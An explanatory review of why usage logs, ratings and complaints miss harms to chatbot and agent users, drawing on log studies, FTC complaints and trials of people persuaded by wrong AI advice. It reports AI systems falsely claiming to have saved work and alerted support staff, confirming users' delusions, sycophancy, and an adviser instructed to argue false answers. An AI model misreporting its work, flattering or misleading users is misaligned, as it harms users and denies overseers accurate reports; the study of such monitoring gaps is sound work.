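# Harms to AI users that usage logs and complaints do not show

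## What developers can see, and why some harms leave no record

An AI chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that its developer has trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fitting replies. An AI agent uses the same kind of model but acts through software on a user's behalf. It can edit files, run code, fill in forms or send messages, and then report what it did.

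Chatbots and agents can both harm the people who use them. A chatbot can give wrong medical or financial advice, nudge someone towards a product or an opinion without disclosing it, or keep someone company so much that they see less of their friends. An agent can report finishing a job that it left undone. Someone who hands over enough work may lose the ability to do it alone, which researchers call deskilling. Developers look for such harms mainly through passive observation, which means studying the conversation logs, ratings and complaints that ordinary use produces. This works well for harms that annoy users, but badly for harms they never notice, and hardly at all for harms that leave no trace in the conversation.

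### What reaches the developer

The fullest record is the log, which holds the user's messages, the model's replies and, for an agent, the commands it issued. Developers do not have usable logs for every user, though. The analysis of Anthropic's conversations described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) leaves out customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain data. Other companies build products on a developer's model and may share little about how people use them. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, on their own machines. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on 87 papers and three workshops, lists both situations among the gaps in monitoring.

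Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, but few people press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 programmers in their sample sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. An automated analysis of tone classed about 7% of the messages as negative, more than ten times the total number of ratings. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. But tone reflects only what the programmer thought of the reply, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be pleased with a subtly wrong answer or annoyed by a right one.

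Developers also study behavior, since a user who regenerates an answer, rephrases a question or leaves abruptly may be dissatisfied. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding unhappy users of AI agents, treats a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abrupt exit as strong evidence, and rephrasing, repetition and angry language as weaker evidence. Most of these also have innocent explanations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages because satisfied people often just end the conversation, which means an exit can follow either success or failure.

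Rewording is no easier to interpret. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on a working assistant for creative design. The rewording rate was 44.4% among people who used its chat and 33.1% among people who searched a gallery. The chat users mostly wanted changes to something the assistant had already made for them ("make it bluer"), while the gallery users were retrying a failed search, so the higher rate in chat does not show worse service. The apparent abandonment rate in chat, 59.5%, was too high because the software counted people as having given up when they left the chat and then exported their work under a new session.

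Formal complaints are scarcer still. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the news site asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, for a year's complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. These figures can't be used to calculate a complaint rate, because the complaints went to one national agency while the users were worldwide, and some of the 93 complaints concerned subscriptions or fake ChatGPT sites. Asking users directly may not fill the gap. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them.

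Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers have AI models summarize them. Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, extracts the topic of each conversation, groups similar ones and writes a title and description for each group, which staff then browse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent, that it covers only the conversation and not what people did afterwards, and that it misses rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. In ordinary research use, it also discards groups that come from too few accounts, to protect privacy.

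### From a harm to a count

A harm appears in a developer's statistics only if the user notices it and reacts, by complaining, pressing a button or writing something irritated. A person or program at the company must then read that reaction and recognize it as a response to harm.

If a chatbot holds a million conversations and 5% of them contain an error serious enough to matter to the user, that is 50,000 errors. If users notice 10,000 of these, or one in five, and report one in twenty of those they notice, the developer receives 500 reports. A better chatbot, with such errors in only 1% of a million conversations, would also generate 500 reports if its users noticed all 10,000 errors and reported them at the same rate. The report counts would match even though users of the first chatbot missed 40,000 errors and users of the second missed none.

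The arithmetic is a single product:

reports = conversations × error rate × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The developer knows the number of conversations and the number of reports, but not the error rate, the share of errors users catch, or the share of caught errors they report. Any three values for these that multiply to 0.0005 will fit. Changes in the number of reports can be just as misleading. Suppose an update to the 5% chatbot cuts its error rate to 4% but makes the remaining errors more plausible, so that users now catch one in ten. Reports fall by 60%, from 500 to 200, while errors fall by only a fifth. The number of people with an error they never spotted falls from 40,000 to 36,000.

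Ratings can be misread in a similar way. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how often users give a thumbs-down when something goes wrong, which is the proportion needed to count harms.

There is some evidence that users' ratings depend on whether they notice a harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up was above the average for all rated conversations when the transcript showed a user adopting a false belief because of Claude's replies. It was well below average when the transcript showed a user acting against their own values, often with signs of regret. The comparison is rough, because the people who rate conversations are self-selected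 and each rating covered a whole conversation, but the pattern is what one would expect if people mark down only the harms they recognize.

The reading step also misses cases. The *TRACE* system multiplies the weight of each signal by its confidence that the signal is present, and keeps the highest product. A session goes on to diagnosis if that product reaches 0.7 or if the user gave an explicit signal. Some cutoff is unavoidable at this scale, but this one excludes sessions with only medium-weight signals, however many there are, because each has a weight of 0.5. If a user accepts a wrong answer with thanks, *TRACE* has nothing to score. In the transcripts that *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyzed, a monitor that relied on overt signs of trouble would have caught 12% of the failures.

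### Unreported, unnoticed and off-transcript harms

Harms drop out of the record for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An unreported harm is one that somebody noticed but the developer never heard about. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. Gizmodo could not verify the complaint, which the FTC had redacted. Developers can find cases like hers by making it easier to report harms or by surveying a random sample of users and their families.

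An unnoticed harm is one that the user misses but a better-informed reader of the transcript would see. Suppose someone asks how to delete inactive accounts from a database and gets the command "DELETE FROM users", without the condition that restricts it to inactive ones. A database engineer would recognize that this command deletes every account, but a beginner sees only a short, confident answer. The example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which had an AI model plant errors like this in good answers and then tested whether the same model and a smaller one could repair them.

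Experiments that used a second AI to judge answers give reason for caution about relying on one as the better-informed reader. In one experiment, a model revised each answer containing a planted error twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without, and a stronger model judged which revision was better. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, but the judge preferred that revision in just 54.6% of them. In the rest, it chose the answer that was still wrong or declared a tie. In another test, a model acting as judge picked the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. In real conversations, the judge was right in as few as 34% of such cases, though this figure is less reliable because the automated check on which answers had been fixed agreed only weakly with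 human annotators. The planted-error experiments are still enough to show that an AI reader that misses the same errors as the AI it checks is not better informed, and that a user who objects may have information that neither model has.

Even an expert reading the transcript would not find an off-transcript harm, because the decisive fact lies outside the conversation. A ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania, who was using it to organize writing about an illness, complained to the FTC about what happened over three days in April 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said several times that it had saved all of the work and had alerted human support staff. Neither was true, and the documents came back mostly blank or in fragments. Until then, the conversation would have looked like attentive service. Only checking the storage and the support queue could have shown whether ChatGPT's claims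 were true.

Some harms happen after a conversation ends, so its log can't show them. Sharma and colleagues could record a harm as having happened only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so they regard their rates as a probable lower bound. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted may never come back to mention it. Other harms can be identified only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. If a person grows lonelier over a year of talking to a chatbot, the log will look much the same as if the loneliness had come first, or if the chatbot had kept it from getting worse. Rao and colleagues relay a related concern that harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

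### How much a clean log proves

A developer who searches the logs for a harm and finds none has learned something only if the harm would have shown. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, where odds of 1 to 4 that a harm exists mean one chance in five:

odds after a clean log = odds before × (chance of a clean log if the harm exists ÷ chance of a clean log if it does not)

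Suppose a developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a harm exists, and that a search of the logs comes up clean 95% of the time when it doesn't. If the harm is one that users notice and complain about loudly, the search might come up clean only 10% of the time when the harm exists. A clean search then multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers them to roughly 1 to 38, and the developer can reasonably turn to other worries. If the harm would stay hidden half the time, a clean search lowers the odds only to about 1 to 8.

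An agent may sometimes report saving files that it never saved, in the same words as a truthful report. The log then looks equally clean whether or not the files were saved. The fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. Another million clean conversations would not change the odds, since each multiplies them by 1. The 500 reports in the earlier example are also useless because both chatbots produce them.

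Clean logs are evidence only against harms that would have appeared in them. As developers rule out those harms, hidden harms make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even though they are no more likely than before.

A model that invents saved files will probably also make mistakes that users catch, so a log without such mistakes is some evidence against hidden faults too. This means the fraction is somewhat below 1. How far below depends on how closely visible and hidden faults are linked, and developers cannot determine that from a log that contains only the visible ones.

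### What trials and audits add

An active design is a study that intervenes or brings in outside facts instead of waiting for users to react. Passive observation lacks both ground truth and a counterfactual, and an active design supplies at least one of them.

Ground truth is the correct answer or the actual state of affairs, established independently of what the AI said. Rao and colleagues found in the literature that ground truth for AI systems in live use is often late, expensive or unavailable. In an audit, researchers avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know. They may use simulated users, which are scripted personas or AIs playing people, to ask the questions, and then score the replies. With an agent, they inspect the files, bookings or database afterwards, and record a false success if the agent reported finishing a task that it hadn't finished.

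A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same user without the AI, or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe this, because a person cannot both use and not use a chatbot over the same year, so researchers need a comparison group. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and struggling students may rely on them more. A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance, which makes the groups roughly similar in loneliness, skill, income and everything that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes from the assignment or from luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow.

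Trials use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If test scores have an SD of 10 points and people who practiced with AI score 2 points lower once they lose access to it, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

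If a trial offers 1,000 people a chatbot, perhaps 400 will open it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect over all 1,000, including those who never opened it. If the chatbot lowers well-being by 0.5 SD in each of the 400 and does nothing to the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.2 SD. A small average can therefore hide a large harm to a few people. Dropping the other 600 from the analysis would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed, because it would compare people who chose to use the chatbot with a comparison group that also includes people who would have chosen not to.

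| Design | What researchers do | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with known answers | Ask a chatbot questions with established answers, often through simulated users | Ground truth |
| Check of an agent's work | Compare the agent's report with the files or records it left | Ground truth |
| Planted-error experiment | Show people advice that is known to be wrong and see who notices | Ground truth, and a counterfactual if chance decides who gets the wrong advice |
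| Steering experiment | Assign people by chance to a neutral AI or one with a hidden aim, then compare their choices | Counterfactual |
| Deactivation experiment | Pay a randomly chosen part of a product's users to stop for a time | Counterfactual |
| A/B test | Give live users one of two versions by chance (developers run these themselves) | Counterfactual |
| Holdout group | Keep randomly chosen users off a feature for a long time | Counterfactual |
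| Skill test after removal | Let a random half practice with AI, then test everyone without it | Both |

Active designs are also limited, because each one tests only for what somebody thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio partly because tests before release can cover only the problems that testers foresee. An unforeseen harm is more likely to appear first in a complaint or an unusual cluster of conversations. The Pennsylvania complaint cannot show how often ChatGPT reports saving work that it has not saved, but it gives an auditor a specific problem to check for.

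## What analyses of real conversations have found

Developers and researchers already hold millions of conversations, and having an AI model read them costs far less than running a trial. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio, the summarizing tool used at Anthropic, costs $48.81. Two large analyses from 2026 used AI models to read conversations closely instead of counting complaints. One found many more failures than users had reacted to, and the other found that severe cases of the harms it looked for were rare.

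### Failures that drew no reaction

Potts and Sudhof studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof excluded explicit content, attempts to break ChatGPT's rules and immediate refusals, then randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify whether each one contained a failure and, if so, whether the user had reacted to it.

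Opus labeled 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as containing some failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for instance by correcting ChatGPT or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user reacted to one fault but missed another. A monitor that relies on complaints could therefore flag at most 21% of the failed conversations, and in about four in ten of those, the complaints would reveal only some of the faults.

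The most common failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, where the conversation stops with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. The next most common were the silent mismatch, a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the confidence trap, a wrong but confidently worded answer from ChatGPT that the user accepts. Each of these three was more common than all the visible failures combined. Rarer types included repeating an answer despite corrections and contradicting an earlier statement without acknowledging it.

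Users' reactions also depended on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check an answer by running it. A chatbot's developer who compared complaints across subjects might conclude that it was worst at coding, when coders were better at noticing its mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" when the user doesn't react to it, but an AI reader found all of these failures in ordinary transcripts. Developers could run the same analysis on their own logs, which would recover part of the 79% that they miss by waiting for complaints. Even the 63% would not include harms that leave no trace in the transcript, like the files that ChatGPT falsely said it had saved.

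Users who don't object may still have noticed the failure, since someone who sees that an answer is wrong and closes the window leaves the same transcript as someone who believes it. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%, which is a fairer estimate of how often users who continue a conversation let a failure pass.

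### How far to trust the labels

Potts and Sudhof tested their method by having Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the same 10,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When both models read the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62.

Potts and Sudhof found this unsatisfactory and split the work into two stages. First, three AI models tagged each conversation turn by turn, using 50 tags for what the AI did (such as making a factual error) and 13 for what the user did (such as expressing frustration). The labeling model then saw only a short report of these tags, including where the three models had disagreed, instead of the conversation itself. With this method, kappa rose to 0.84.

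The simple agreement rate rose from 86% to 94%, but these percentages overstate how often the models chose the same label. They appear to average four yes-or-no decisions per conversation, one for each possible label (no failure, visible, invisible or mixed). Two models that choose different labels still agree about the two labels that neither chose. An agreement rate of 86% therefore means that the models labeled about 28% of conversations differently, and 94% means about 12%.

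The two-stage method made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since two readers of the same summary tend to agree even where it is wrong. At the tagging stage, the models agreed fairly well about users, such as whether a user had corrected the AI (kappa 0.70), less well about whether the AI had made a factual error (0.49), and hardly at all about whether it had silently assumed something (0.20). When the models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway, the most common failure type.

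Potts and Sudhof had no ground truth to settle such disagreements, and they point out that a person may need to do extensive research to check a single transcript thoroughly. The true figure could be much higher or lower than 63%. The finding that invisible failures outnumber visible ones is more reliable, because even if half of the invisible failures were false alarms, the remaining 24,684 would still be three times the number of visible ones.

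### The same prompts with newer models

The models behind WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models answer the same messages, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones. Sonnet 4.6, for example, went ahead with an unclear request without asking what the user meant in 21.7% of its replies, compared with 39.5% of the originals.

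Most of the remaining failures again received the "invisible" label, but no user saw the new replies or could have reacted to them, so the label is not evidence about users.

The fall in failures is large enough that much of it is probably real, though the new rate may be too low. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labels may be good partly because Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the models that wrote the WildChat replies. In the rerun, though, it judged its own replies and those of models close to its own level. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one judge picked the corrected revision in 80.9% of cases when a small model had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when a larger model had. The larger model's leftover errors were probably also harder to spot, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the ​result suggests that AI readers are least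 reliable on the newest models.

The 41.7% and 63% failure rates are hard to reconcile. If single-message conversations in general failed 41.7% of the time, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed for the overall rate to reach 63%. Either the 2,000 conversations were unrepresentative or the labeling was stricter in the main analysis.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for a narrower set of harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy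 above nature against their own values, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user's deeper values are or what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could have disempowered the user. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and shapes how the patient understands their own health, and so has the potential to do harm even without ever abusing that power.

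The team used Clio for part of the analysis. Clio finds similar conversations by turning a short description of each into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that was mass-producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio placed 94% in the right category. However, recognizing a topic is much easier than recognizing a bad answer or working out what a user really intended. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions run their own studies with it.

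A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked for signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up rate where such signs appeared |
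|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | A user says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance | None found | Well below baseline |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% | Well below baseline |

The last column comes from the separate sample of rated conversations, which is why it has an entry for value judgments.

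Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In the cases that raised concern about beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought far more often than it invented facts, which was rare. It treated technical glitches, for instance, as proof that someone was being watched.

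### What the ratings add

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so users at least did not find them unpleasant. The comparison cannot show that users liked these conversations because of the distortion, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, the difference in ratings between distorted beliefs and distorted value judgments or actions comes partly from how the labels work. The signs of a distorted belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of a distorted action were often expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users who have just said their eyes were opened will naturally give better ratings than users who have just expressed regret. The low ratings for actions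 therefore don't show that users usually catch this kind of harm, because the count would miss anyone who sent a message drafted by Claude and never realized that it misrepresented them. The figure for value judgments is the least certain, because the team found no clear examples to check that part of the classifier against.

High ratings for harmful conversations would matter more if developers trained their models to get them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply and is used to guide training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model's scores to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so the scores neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies.

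### Two readings of the low rates

The low rates are evidence that Claude usually behaves well. When a chatbot confirms a delusion or tells someone to leave their partner, the transcript contains the words, so a model reading 1.5 million transcripts should find many cases if the behavior is common. Reasonable allowances for error leave the rates low. In a check on rated conversations, the small screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe signs. If Opus 4.5 then missed half of the severe cases that got through, the true rate for beliefs would still be only about 0.17%.

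The line between severe and moderate cases is blurry, though. One person labeled 50 conversations for comparison, and Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Rating a severe case as moderate counts as coming within one level, so the 96% figure gives little assurance that the count of severe cases is accurate.

The low rate may also reflect what a single transcript leaves out. Fabricated information counts as severe potential for distorted beliefs, but the model reading the transcript can flag only the fabrications it recognizes. It would treat a plausible wrong answer about a drug dose or a tax deadline as help. The low rate is therefore good evidence that Claude seldom explicitly endorses delusions, but weak evidence about how often it misinforms people.

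The rate is also per conversation, so it does not show how many people are affected. If severe cases occurred at random, someone with 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated among a few troubled users, those users would have dozens each and most people would have none. These two situations call for different responses, but Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they cannot tell them apart from their data.

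The logs also don't show why rates changed over time. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time and may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Researchers would need a comparison group to choose between these explanations.

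When the harm is in the text itself, log analysis can lead directly to improvements. In 2026, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations, picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance, and used a classifier to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Willison (2026) quotes the study as finding sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then added guidance examples to the training of its next models, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. This reduction doesn't show whether the people who asked for guidance made better decisions.

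### Linking conversations to outcomes

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish between measurements of what the system does (e.g. a chatbot keeps endorsing its user's views), how people's use of it changes (e.g. a user asks for advice more often), and how the people fare (e.g. a user grows less satisfied with their human relationships). Most log studies cover only the first two.

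*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) links what chatbots say to how much people use them. Some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already attached may both talk romantically and stay longer. Either explanation could be true whether or not they were worse off a month later.

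In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had college students submit their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, each with a note on what they had wanted and how it went. The students rated the 194 usable conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but in 45 of them (23%) the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met. Most of these failures were recognizable only with the note. For example, one student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 and wrote that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, though nothing in the transcript showed this.

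The study was small, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% is not an estimate for students in general. It also includes only problems the students noticed. Conversations with factual errors got an average rating of 3.57, higher than the 2.80 for those where ChatGPT had misunderstood the request, and Ojewale and colleagues suspect that some students had spotted only part of the error. Notes like these are much more useful for finding harms that users notice but don't report than for finding harms they never notice.

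A health questionnaire can reveal things that people would not write in a note. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. In a subset of conversations weighted towards health topics, the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the others. They also used ChatGPT more late at night. ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups, in 16.9% and 16.0% of health-related conversations.

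These differences between groups were far too small to identify individuals. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one without, the best statistical model based on their language picked out the one with symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and it missed half of the people who had them. If a model detects depression this poorly from months of someone's conversations, a developer is unlikely to notice from the logs that a user's mood is slowly getting worse.

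Sehgal and colleagues measured symptoms only once, after most of the conversations had taken place. Depression may have led people to seek support from ChatGPT, ChatGPT may have affected their depression, or something else, such as insomnia or a breakup, may have caused both. The data also don't show whether people used ChatGPT instead of talking to friends and doctors or in addition to it. Repeating the questionnaire would show whose symptoms got worse, but not whether ChatGPT was the reason. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) likewise notes that field logs capture natural behavior across many kinds of people and tasks, which laboratory studies struggle to do, but aren't designed to establish cause and effect.

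## Experiments on whether people notice wrong advice

A transcript rarely shows whether a user who didn't comment on a wrong answer believed it, so researchers give people advice on questions with established answers and record what they decide. Experiments published in 2026 did this with science puzzles, medical scenarios, trivia and the daily work of village health workers. People caught some of the errors, mostly when they were already sure of the right answer or someone told them what it was.

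### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with hypotheses and designs registered in advance. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than chance.

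Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Participants read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct but did not know it had an assigned position.

To give the adviser a track record, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups in which it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

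In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, almost everyone switched answers if the adviser had always been right, and 61% switched even if it had always been wrong. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who got no feedback, and about 90% of them switched whether the adviser had been right or wrong on all four earlier questions. Persuasion does not explain all of the switching, because the researchers estimated that around 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

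In Experiment 3, the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so that hardly anyone would switch by chance. The adviser therefore argued for a wrong answer with everybody, including the people for whom it had been right four times. The researchers also randomly chose which of the 420 students got feedback, because Experiments 1 and 2 had used different people at different times. The table leaves out the students who saw only a one-line hint.

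| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Switched if right half the time | Switched if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
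| 4 (AI advisers) | Participant confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

With feedback, 67% of people in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer for an adviser that had always been right, and only 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% did so for the always-right adviser and 48% for the always-wrong one. That last gap is small enough to be chance, so people without feedback couldn't tell the two advisers apart.

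Feedback protected people from the adviser that was always wrong (21% switched, against 48% without feedback), but it made them easier to mislead if the adviser had been right four times (67% against 38%). With about 50 people in each group, the second difference is also too large to be explained by chance. It may matter more in practice, because the chatbots people use are right far more often than they are wrong. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers for a month and finds them all correct has good reason to stop checking, and will then miss a wrong answer when it comes.

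Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and is lost through bad experience, since participants readily gave way in their first conversation. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of first-conversation disagreements, while human participants in the adviser's role won 50%. In one exploratory comparison from the same experiment, a good record also seemed to raise the AI's success rate, from 74% to 90%. It made almost no difference for the human advisers, who often couldn't explain the correct answers they had to defend.

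### When the truth had an advantage

People could protect themselves from wrong advice by arguing back if false claims were much harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which people could not tell from the adviser's record whether it was right this time. The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false claim, but only by about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, compared with about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident.

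Most of that advantage came from people who were right to begin with. According to the researchers' statistical model, the AI could talk 82% of them out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident, and 60% if they were 90% confident. Confidence is an unreliable defense, though, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who said they knew more about physics or logic were no harder to mislead, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder.

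The truth also had an advantage only in conversation. When participants saw only a one-line hint giving the "correct" answer, false hints worked as well as true ones. In conversation, some false positions were hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the team had dropped the positions that were hardest to defend, but probably also because it follows instructions more strictly.

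People did not become warier of the AI even when they rejected its false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people who got no feedback accepted the AI's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They rejected about half of the false claims, yet an AI that had made four false claims was as persuasive in the fifth conversation as one that had made none. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

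People who did recognize a bad adviser could not tell why it was bad. Participants in Experiment 1 rated the likelihood that the always-wrong adviser had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. A developer could learn from such a user's complaint that something was wrong, but not whether the model had made a mistake or had worked against the user.

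These switching rates do not measure how often people accept wrong advice in everyday use. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, nobody was rewarded for correct answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. An AI told to defend a falsehood may also argue harder for it than a chatbot that has made a mistake. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply to everyday use, because the groups in Experiment 3 differed only by chance and had the same questions, adviser and rules.

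### Medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions closer to the ones people bring to chatbots. It gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

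The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

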